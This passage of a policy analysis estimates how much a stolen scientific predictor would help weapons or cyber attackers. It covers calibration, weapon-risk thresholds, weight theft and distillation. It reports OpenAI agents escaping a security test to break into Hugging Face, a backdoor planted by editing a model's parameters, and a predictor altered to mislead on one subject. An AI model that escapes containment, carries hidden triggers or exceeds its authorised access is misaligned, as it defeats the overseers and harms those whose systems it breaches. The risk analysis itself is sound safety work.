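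To see how many experiments this could save, suppose that a reaction's yield depends on ten conditions, each either present or absent. A system that treated each of the 1,024 combinations as a separate fact would need to test them all. But if each condition raises or lowers the yield by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions are, only 11 numbers matter: a starting yield and ten effects. With perfect measurements, 11 well-chosen experiments would be enough to predict the other 1,013 results. If any two conditions could also interact, there would be 45 more numbers to find, and 56 experiments would be enough.

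These savings depend on having the right kind of theory. If three conditions together caused an explosion, neither of the simpler theories would predict it. Ordinary language models can also learn general patterns, so Scientist AI's advantage over an open agent would be a matter of degree. No public experiment has compared the two approaches on the same scientific data.

The main objection is that a better method of inference cannot supply facts that are missing from the evidence. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and a dataset D, Bayes' rule gives

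P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)]

The last ratio shows how much better T₁ predicted the data. If both theories predicted everything in the dataset equally well, the ratio is 1, and the data don't favour either one. Suppose T₁ implies that the new catalyst will work and T₂ implies that it will fail. Suppose also that the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description, and that T₁ is three bits shorter. The predictor would then favour T₁ by 8 to 1 and give the catalyst an 89% chance of working, purely because T₁ is shorter. More computing power would not help, but a single experiment might settle the question.

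This limit may be especially important for misuse. Responsible scientists avoid some dangerous experiments and do not publish the results of others, so there would often be little public evidence on an attacker's questions. A predictor might correctly assign a 50% probability to an answer, which would keep the attacker from being overconfident but would not provide the missing fact.

Existing evidence can contain answers that nobody has noticed, for instance when two papers in different fields together imply something that neither reports. Current models can already do some of the work of finding them. When SecureBio gave the pre-release GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study that had not yet been published. This is only one example, and proposing a sensible experiment is easier than predicting its result, but it shows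 that current models can already suggest good research directions. A predictor would add to this by predicting which of those directions would succeed, which would be particularly useful where experiments are expensive.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic distinguishes between help with known weapons and help with novel ones, which suggests where it thinks deeper knowledge matters. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, defines basic training as something like an undergraduate science degree, and records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the main constraint on developing new weapons.

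Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, concludes that the model has CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. In June, Anthropic had reached the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5 but called the judgement on novel weapons (CB-2) much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

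A model can give that kind of help without reaching CB-2, which is a high threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the definition used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic revised it in 2026 to cover only models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, and called this a clarification. A stolen predictor could save a team of specialists months of work without replacing any of them, so the theft could be harmful even if the predictor was below CB-2.

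Outsiders cannot easily check these findings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Automated tests are easier to repeat, but the two in the September system card concern modelling or designing biological molecules, which is only part of developing a weapon.

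Anthropic's distinction suggests that a stolen predictor would add less to work on known weapons than on novel ones. Open models probably already provide much of the help with known weapons, given their results in practical laboratory tests, though Anthropic's findings cover only its own models. Novel weapons depend more on rare expertise, where open models trail by 20 points on SecureBio's test. Even a predictor that only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on that test would give the group knowledge that the leading closed developers try to withhold. A stolen predictor would also have no block like the one Anthropic placed on almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic did this partly because it feared that access to the raw model could speed up state weapons programmes.

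### Specialised biology models

Besides general-purpose agents, the group could use specialised biology models without stealing anything. These models learn mainly from data about molecules and can, for instance, predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins. Many are free to download, but some developers keep the weights private and sell access instead. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites and other interfaces that hide the weights and data.

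The baseline should include these models together with an agent that can run them. A general predictor that learned mostly from text would probably not beat a specialised model at its task. It might be more useful for deciding when to trust the specialised model's output, particularly for molecules unlike those in the specialised model's training data. Scientist AI's design suits this role because it treats a program's output as a fact and could use it as evidence.

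Keeping a specialised model private may also protect less than it seems to. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biology tools from the papers describing them, and the rebuilt versions averaged 82% of the originals' reported performance. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed model, so open agents may do worse for now. As they improve, however, a published description may become almost as useful as the weights, which would raise the baseline further.

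Some developers of open biology models have tried to reduce misuse, often by leaving hazardous data out of training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose agents could help people undo such safeguards. Agents could do this more easily if the missing data were public and the model took little compute to retrain. The gap in the model's knowledge would last longer if the data were secret or took years of laboratory work to collect.

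The evidence from general-purpose models is mixed, as Casper and colleagues note. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After further training to stop both models refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Halving the data had therefore made little difference to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how long the effect of excluding the data completely would last.

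LawZero could leave hazardous data out of a predictor's training too, but this might work less well than for an ordinary model. Scientist AI is supposed to infer facts that are not in its data. The better it became at predicting untested cases, the more of the omitted material it might reconstruct from the rest of biology. Leaving data out would work best for facts that only an experiment can reveal, because the predictor could not derive them from theory in the remaining data.

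### Skill, materials and equipment

Even perfect knowledge would not give an attacker the skill to carry out a plan. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, nearly a third of the people with models failed to grow cells to the required standard, although they could try as often as they liked. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better than text for teaching skills such as sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A predictor that returns probabilities would be even less suited than text to teaching these skills.

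The trial's organisers also gave participants a laboratory and materials, and Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show whether anyone could set up a working laboratory alone. Without that help, an attacker would have to find a place to work, buy equipment and obtain controlled materials without attracting attention. Better knowledge might help them find cheaper equipment or succeed in fewer attempts, but suppliers could still refuse their orders.

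A simple calculation shows how much these limits matter:

chance of success = chance that the plan is sound × chance of carrying out a sound plan

Suppose a predictor raises the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 80%. For a group with a 10% chance of carrying out a sound plan, the overall chance of success would rise from 5% to 8%, a gain of 3 percentage points. A group with trained staff, money and a laboratory might have a 60% chance of carrying it out, so its chance of success would rise from 30% to 48%, a gain of 18 points. The second group gains six times as much from the same knowledge, which fits Anthropic's concern about well-resourced attackers.

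Automation could make a group's lack of hands-on skill less of a limit. GovAI expects that agents may eventually run laboratory equipment and learn from the results, and thinks experts can already use them to test many more designs than before. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on a set of computer-based biology tasks that included writing code for a laboratory robot, although it sometimes made simple coding errors. Robots would make a good plan more useful, because fewer failures would come from unskilled lab work. The group would still need to obtain the robots and the materials.

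## What are well-calibrated probabilities worth to an attacker?

A scientific predictor returns only probabilities, so a thief would benefit mostly by using them to choose between plans. That requires resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates cases that will succeed from cases that will fail. Current language models are badly overconfident, but people can often correct this easily if they have a record of past results. Resolution is much harder to add, and a group that already has an open agent would gain little from a stolen predictor that lacks it. Nobody has measured either property in a Scientist AI.

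### Ten routes and two attempts

Suppose a chemist has ten possible routes to a new dye. One route succeeds in 60% of attempts and each of the other nine in 10%. The chemist doesn't know which route is best and can make only two attempts.

One adviser gives every route a 15% chance. This is the true average for the ten routes, so the adviser is calibrated, but the advice doesn't help the chemist choose between them. If the chemist picks two different routes at random, there is a 20% chance that the good one is among them and a 28% chance overall that at least one succeeds.

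Another adviser gives the best route 95% and the other nine 40% each. All ten numbers are far too high, but the best route still ranks first. If the chemist tries that route twice and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If instead one failure meant that the route could never work in this laboratory, the chemist should switch to another route for the second attempt, and the chance would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 64%.

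The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, combines calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. After grouping forecasts that state the same probability, we can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

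Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. Both averages give more weight to larger groups. Uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by the overall failure rate, and no forecaster can change it.

| Adviser's estimates | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Chance of success in two attempts |
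|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for every route | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 28% |
| 95% for the best route, 40% for the others | 0.0933 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1983 | 84% |
| 60% for the best route, 10% for the others | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1050 | 84% |

The overconfident adviser has the worst Brier score, but it triples the chemist's chance of success compared with the useless adviser. Knowing that a predictor is well calibrated would therefore help little in estimating how much a thief could do with it.

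### When the size of the number matters

The perfectly accurate adviser in the last row of the table is no more useful than the overconfident one, because the chemist had already decided to make two attempts. Calibration matters when a decision depends on how high a probability is, such as whether to act at all. If success is worth 3 units and failure costs 7, acting pays on average only when

3p > 7(1 − p), which means p > 70%

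A chemist with a calibrated estimate of 60% should hold back, but one who believes an estimate of 95% goes ahead and loses 1 unit on average.

In the same way, calibration could deter an attacker. Suppose 100 groups each have a plan and face this 70% threshold. Half of the plans have a 75% chance of success and the other half have a 45% chance.

| Advice to the groups | Groups that act | Expected successes | Expected failures |
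|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every plan (overconfident) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 60% for every plan (calibrated, no resolution) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true 75% or 45% (calibrated, with resolution) | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

Overconfident advice produces the largest number of successful attacks in this example, so replacing it with accurate advice would reduce the harm. But if the groups would have done nothing without advice, accurate advice would lead to 37.5 additional successful attacks. The effect of a stolen predictor depends partly on what attackers would have believed without it. Accurate estimates also deter only attackers who have something to lose. If an attacker gained 9 units from success and lost 1 from failure, attacking would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%, and even a discouraging estimate would usually be higher than that.

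Accurate advice also lets attackers avoid most of their failures, which often alert defenders to an attack. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) argue that an agent that can predict its own failures has more potential for misuse in cyberattacks, because a failed action can lead to detection.

Calibration also helps someone decide when to give up on an approach. Suppose a new route has a 60% chance of being workable in the chemist's laboratory. If it is, half of all attempts succeed, and if not, none do. The alternative is an old route that succeeds 10% of the time. After three failures, the chance that the next attempt on the new route will succeed is about 8%, so the chemist should switch. A chemist who started 95% sure that the new route was workable would switch only after seven failures.

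The same applies to choosing what to test first. Suppose an experiment has failed, and there is a 60% chance that the cause is a faulty heater, which takes four days to check, and a 30% chance that it is a contaminated chemical, which takes one day. Checking the chemical first takes 3.8 days on average, and checking the heater first takes 4.4. If the chance of contamination were 10%, starting with the heater would be slightly faster. The heater is the more likely cause in both cases, so ranking the causes correctly would not tell the chemist which to check first.

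### Choosing the best-looking of many plans

An open agent can write a hundred plans quickly, and a group could use the predictor to pick the most promising. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an error that this kind of selection causes in business decisions. Every estimate is somewhat too high or too low, and the plan with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated. It therefore tends to do worse than predicted, even if the estimates are right on average.

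If the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the size of this bias depends on the number of plans and the spread of the errors.

| Number of plans | How far the highest estimate is too high, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 30 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |

Suppose each of 100 plans has a 30% chance of success, and a group's estimates of those chances have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 55%. If the group acts on anything above 50%, it will go ahead with a plan that has a 70% chance of failing.

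The bias is smaller when some plans are better than others, because the plan that looks best is then more often the best. If three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations. If they are two apart, it is too high by 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in a simulation.

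Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what was already known about plans of that type. If both the true chances and the errors follow normal distributions, then

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true chances and σ is that of the errors. Suppose the true chances vary around 30% with a τ of 5 points, and σ is 10 points, so w is 0.2. The best-looking of 100 plans will then have an estimate of about 58%, which the formula reduces to about 36%. The reduced figure is the posterior mean, the average chance of success for plans with that estimate. Posterior means are right on average at every level of the estimate, so picking the plan with the highest one creates no bias.

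If all the errors have the same spread, the adjustment leaves the order of the plans unchanged. The group picks the same plan but learns that it is a poor one. When some estimates are more reliable than others, the order can change. A plan with an estimate of 50% and a σ of only 5 points has an adjusted estimate of 40%, so it ranks above the plan whose unadjusted estimate was 58%.

In theory, well-calibrated probabilities are a clear advantage of Scientist AI over an ordinary model. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that if a model is overconfident in its picture of the world, a search for good plans can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by averaging over theories. An exact posterior would not be biased, however many plans the attacker compared.

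Q only approximates the posterior, though, and a search over many plans would tend to pick the ones Q overrates most. Even if Q's errors had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good plans would look 5 points better than it was. Training might also miss an important theory, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and the averages would then leave out a possible reason for the plan to fail.

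### How well calibrated are current models?

Most measurements so far show that models are very overconfident. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable models were generally no better at telling which, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

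In another of their experiments, each model chose whether to accept or decline each of nine contracts in turn. It earned $1 for completing a contract and lost $1 for failing, and it had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after seeing its earlier results, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. The models that improved had become only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. They earned more mainly because they declined more contracts, which made better use of the ability they already had to tell them apart.

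The results are worse for longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed models on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column shows how often a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct solution than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

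| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate | Success rated above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Asking several models did not solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

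*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a scientific predictor's work. It contains 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training. They also could not search the web. Fifteen models, including open ones from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly.

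The models and experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. They did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, but their own ratings didn't identify those questions. An expert who can tell which results are predictable could skip some experiments and use the laboratory for the rest. A stolen predictor would have to judge this at least as well to offer more than such an expert.

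In the same test, models usually became less accurate when they wrote their own background notes before answering, while notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3%. Scientist AI's Explainer could face a similar problem, because it proposes statements that may help Q to answer. Q would assign a probability to each statement instead of assuming that it was true, which might avoid the problem, but nobody has tested this.

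All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current open agents are more capable. They may also be better calibrated, but Barkan and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that they are.

### Reinforcement learning and its repairs

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the later stages of training. Earlier research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that before those stages, language models are generally well calibrated about which word comes next. Reinforcement learning often gives a correct answer full reward even if the model was guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can worsen calibration because guesses are not penalised. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that on mathematics problems, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy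 was more than 30 percentage points for every model before this kind of training, which then made the overconfidence worse.

Changing the reward can prevent this damage. Damani and colleagues added a proper scoring rule, which scores probabilities so that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief (the Brier score is one example). Models trained with the new reward became better calibrated, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

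Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that a small detail of the training method can matter just as much. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward, also a proper scoring rule, was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. If the true chance is 60%, the average reward is −0.67 for an estimate of 60% and −1.23 for an estimate of 95%, so this reward should discourage overconfidence.

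However, a popular training method called GRPO made the model very overconfident. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the spread of the rewards. Once the model leans towards "yes", its rewards are more spread out when the true result is "no". The division therefore shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong, which pushes the model towards even more extreme estimates.

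| Training method | Average calibration gap | Positive result rated above negative |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29 points | 69% |
| GRPO without the division | 4 points | 72% |

Removing the division almost eliminated the calibration gap on gene effects the model had not seen in training, but it barely changed how well the model ranked the genes. Anyone with an open model and enough recorded results can therefore get calibrated predictions of some biological experiments without stealing anything, but better calibration will not necessarily make the model much better at picking out the experiments that will work.

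*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a training stage, before reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to use a wider range of confidence levels. It reports better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. As developers of open models adopt such methods, a stolen predictor's advantage in calibration will probably shrink.

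### Recalibrating an open agent

A group can also correct an agent's estimates without retraining it. In a common method called Platt scaling, a formula converts each stated probability p into a corrected one, p′:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

The group chooses the a and b that make the corrected estimates best fit a record of past successes and failures. Fitting them takes almost no computing power. Kaddour and colleagues found that this correction cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration gap from 42 points to 1. The gap would probably be larger on new tasks, because in a sample of 100, chance alone would usually give a perfectly calibrated forecaster a gap of more than 1 point.

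If a is positive, this correction can't change the order of the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates barely distinguished its successes from its failures, so after correction nearly all of them would be close to the average success rate of 35%, much like the estimates of the adviser who gave every route a 15% chance.

Changing the instructions can also improve how well models rank successes above failures. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for faults, Claude Opus 4.5 rated successes above failures 64% of the time instead of 55%, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 51% to 57%, but GPT-5.2-Codex did not improve. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but the method is cheap, at about $0.52 per review instead of $0.23.

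Both approaches become less reliable in a new field. Suppose a group learns from software tasks that when its agent estimates a 77% chance of success, the true chance is 22%. If plans given the same 77% estimate in a new field succeed only 5% of the time, the corrected estimate of 22% is still more than four times the true rate. The group would need results from the new field to correct the estimate further. If the true success rate is 20%, an estimate from 100 results has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points for an estimate from 5 results. At one laboratory attempt a month, collecting 100 results would take more than eight years.

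The group could look for results in published research instead. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 (about $830 per question) and 7,380 hours of experts' time on their questions, then published them for anyone to use. But the confidence of the models they tested was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right, so recalibration would give every answer about a 20% chance of being right. Published results might also differ from those an attacker needs.

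The predictor could also do badly in a new field, because too little data can mislead even an exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues hope that when evidence is thin, several theories will remain plausible, so Q will give cautious estimates instead of confident errors. If this worked, a thief would get calibrated estimates even in fields with no past results, which recalibration needs. Cautious estimates would help the thief avoid bad bets, but they would identify good ones only if Q also had resolution in that field.

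### When prediction saves the most

The value of a good prediction depends on what it replaces. If the chemist with ten routes keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, picking a route at random each time takes an average of 6.7 attempts. Always using the best route takes an average of 1.7, so good advice saves five attempts. The table shows how much good advice is worth in different circumstances, including when a failed attempt might lead the chemist's employer to cancel the project.

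| Circumstances | Random route each time | Best route each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time if an attempt takes a minute | 6.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time if an attempt takes a month | 6.7 months | 1.7 months |
| Chance of success before cancellation, if each failure has a 0.1% risk of cancellation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Chance of success before cancellation, if each failure has a 10% risk of cancellation | 64% | 94% |

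The same advice saves five minutes in one case and five months in another. It raises the chance of success by half a percentage point when failures are almost harmless and by 30 points when they are dangerous. For an attacker, detection would have the same effect as cancellation.

Much software testing costs little because an agent can run the program in private. At the illustrative prices used earlier for a converted predictor, judging one action with 50 sets of statements would cost about 50 cents, which may be more than the trial itself. But a failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders, and the attacker cannot repeat it in private. A predictor might therefore help little in finding a software flaw but more in deciding whether to use it.

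Laboratory trials are usually slow and expensive. Sehwag and colleagues give the example of growing protein crystals, where the choice of conditions can determine whether a project leads to months of productive research or a dead end. For illicit work, each trial might also require materials that attract attention. Resolution would be most valuable here, because a group that could make only two or three attempts would need to choose them well.

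However, slow trials also make it hard for a thief to find out whether the predictor is any good. A group could check a few hundred software predictions against actual results in a day, but in the laboratory it might have to spend most of its money and time on the predictor's first few recommendations before it had enough results to judge them.

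## Who would gain, and for how long?

The stolen weights could end up with a state intelligence service, a criminal group, an employee of the developer or, after a leak, anyone who downloads them. Their gains would differ because some have scientists and laboratories and others have only a laptop. Most of the gains would shrink as open agents catch up with the predictor.

### Who could steal the weights?

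RAND, a US research organisation, published the usual scale for ranking attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report divides hacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies both scales to protecting developers' techniques and know-how.

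| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
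| OC4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 leading experts, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND put insiders in OC3 although they have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, because they already have access and take about as much investment to stop. A system at SL2 has no specific defence against insiders. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, a model of 1.4 terabytes, the size of a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take 16 days to copy. A predictor a tenth of that size would take less than two days.

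The highest level of security is still some years away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take longest to arrange. If LawZero finished a predictor before then, the most capable states could probably steal it.

These classes rank people by their ability to steal a model, not their ability to use it. According to RAND, someone who has stolen the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to misuse them, and the architecture is easier to steal than the weights. A thief with Scientist AI's Predictor would also need a substitute for the contextualization software.

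### Thefts, leaks and copying so far

In 2024 RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral. The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 did not involve stolen weights.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating and had no indication of any effect on its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would be impossible with a stolen copy. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and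 Major Source Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent, by accident. That code was part of a scaffold and contained no weights.

Distillation, which copies a model by querying it, has happened on a much larger scale. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is about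 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped the average account.

If LawZero opened a public interface, other developers could also distill its predictor by collecting its probabilities and training an open model on them, much as Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's estimates. The copy would probably be less accurate on questions unlike those the developers had asked. But it would still raise the baseline, so stealing the weights would add less.

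Public cases are little evidence of how often states steal weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Do the most capable thieves need it least?

One reassuring argument is that better security would leave only thieves who had little to gain from the weights. If a developer reaches SL3, most criminals and insiders will fail, and only states will be left. A state that can assign a hundred specialists to a theft can also hire biologists, build laboratories and train its own models. In the earlier example, hiring an expert cut the stolen model's uplift from 7 points to 2.

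This argument wrongly treats all resources as substitutes for the predictor. An expert may be a substitute, by knowing what the predictor knows, but a laboratory makes that knowledge more useful. The earlier invented example multiplied the chance of a sound plan by the chance of carrying it out. The table extends that example to a state with its own specialists.

| Holder | Chance of a sound plan, without and with the predictor | Chance of carrying it out | Overall chance of success | Uplift |
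|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with specialists in the field | 75% → 80% | 60% | 45% → 48% | 3 points |
| State without them | 50% → 80% | 60% | 30% → 48% | 18 points |
| Small group without a good laboratory | 50% → 80% | 10% | 5% → 8% | 3 points |

A state with specialists would gain little because it already knows most of what it could learn from the predictor. A small group would gain just as little because it can't carry out good plans. A state that has money and laboratories but lacks the right specialists would gain the most. Such states may well exist, because a country can be good at hacking without being good at every science. For example, RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, which would build a lot of hacking skill but not expertise in fields such as virology.

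A state might also steal a predictor even if it expected to gain only a few points from it. RAND notes that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them much less than it would a newcomer. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, and a state could use those techniques in its own models.

Research on cyberattacks gives a little evidence against a simple rule that stronger attackers gain less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine different attacks, by attackers ranging from amateurs to states. It estimates that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine, and it finds no consistent difference in how much AI helped weaker and stronger attackers. But the baseline was an attacker with little or no AI, and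 most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

Insiders are a clearer exception to the reassuring argument, because they can take the weights without a state's resources. An insider might also copy the Explainer and the contextualization software, and would know how to run them. One person would rarely have a laboratory or the hardware for a very large model, so the insider would probably gain little outside computer-based work. The greater danger is that the insider passes the copy on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacks the means to use a stolen technique could sell it to someone better equipped. They see this as less of an issue for ordinary weights, which are easier to use, but a predictor that needs expensive hardware and unusual inputs would be more like a technique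 in this respect.

AI may also let more people steal weights. In an essay for the policy institute IFP, researchers behind RAND's framework expect AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said the attack took hours and would typically have taken a talented hacker a couple of weeks. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, said in TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* that technology available outside the leading laboratories could already do the same. If he is right, a small group with open agents might soon manage thefts that RAND's table assigns to a syndicate.

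### Criminal buyers and public leaks

A criminal group that buys the weights probably has servers and skilled hackers but few scientists. It already has capable open agents for ordinary cybercrime. A predictor might help the group decide which intrusions to risk, but the improvement would usually be small. The predictor could matter more to a group with a laboratory, though few criminals have a reason to run one for anything as difficult as an untested biological design.

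Buyers would also have trouble telling whether a stolen model had been altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check the cryptographic signature on an open model's file, which confirms that it matches the published original (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A stolen private model normally has no published original for comparison. Tests of its behaviour could miss a hidden change. In one experiment, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Someone could similarly make a predictor give false probabilities on a single subject and accurate ones everywhere else. A buyer who tested it on a few hundred ordinary questions would conclude that it was sound.

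A public leak would give the weights to many more people, most of whom could do little with them. Many would lack the hardware, and hosting companies would have legal reasons to refuse a stolen model. But a tiny uplift adds up over many attempts. If 10,000 people each made one attempt, and the predictor raised each person's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point, the leak would add one success on average, compared with 0.03 from one attempt by the state with specialists. People would also share compressed versions and better scaffolds, making the model easier for the average user to run.

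Once leaked publicly, the predictor would be an open-weight model and part of everyone's baseline. Another thief who stole the same weights the next day would gain nothing from them, although the leak would have raised the total risk.

### How long would the advantage last?

For a holder who keeps the weights private, the advantage ends when open agents match the predictor on the skill that matters:

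window of advantage = lead at the time of theft − time needed to obtain the weights and put them to use

If the predictor is six months ahead of open agents when it is stolen and the thief needs two months to make it work, the thief has a four-month advantage. A criminal who buys the same weights three months after the theft and also needs two months to set them up has only one month. The lead must be measured on the day of the theft. If the predictor is six months ahead when the developer finishes it but is stolen two months later, the lead has fallen to four months and the thief's advantage to two.

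The uplift may also shrink during the four months. Suppose the thief makes one attempt a month. If the uplift stays at 7 points, the theft adds 0.28 successes on average. If it instead falls steadily from 7 points on the day of the theft to zero six months later, it averages 2.3 points over the four months, and the theft adds only 0.09 successes. In practice, the uplift would fall in jumps, whenever someone released a better open model.

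A patient group could wait six months and use open agents. For such a group, the theft brings an attack forward by four months but doesn't make a new kind of attack possible. Those months still matter if defenders would have used them to prepare.

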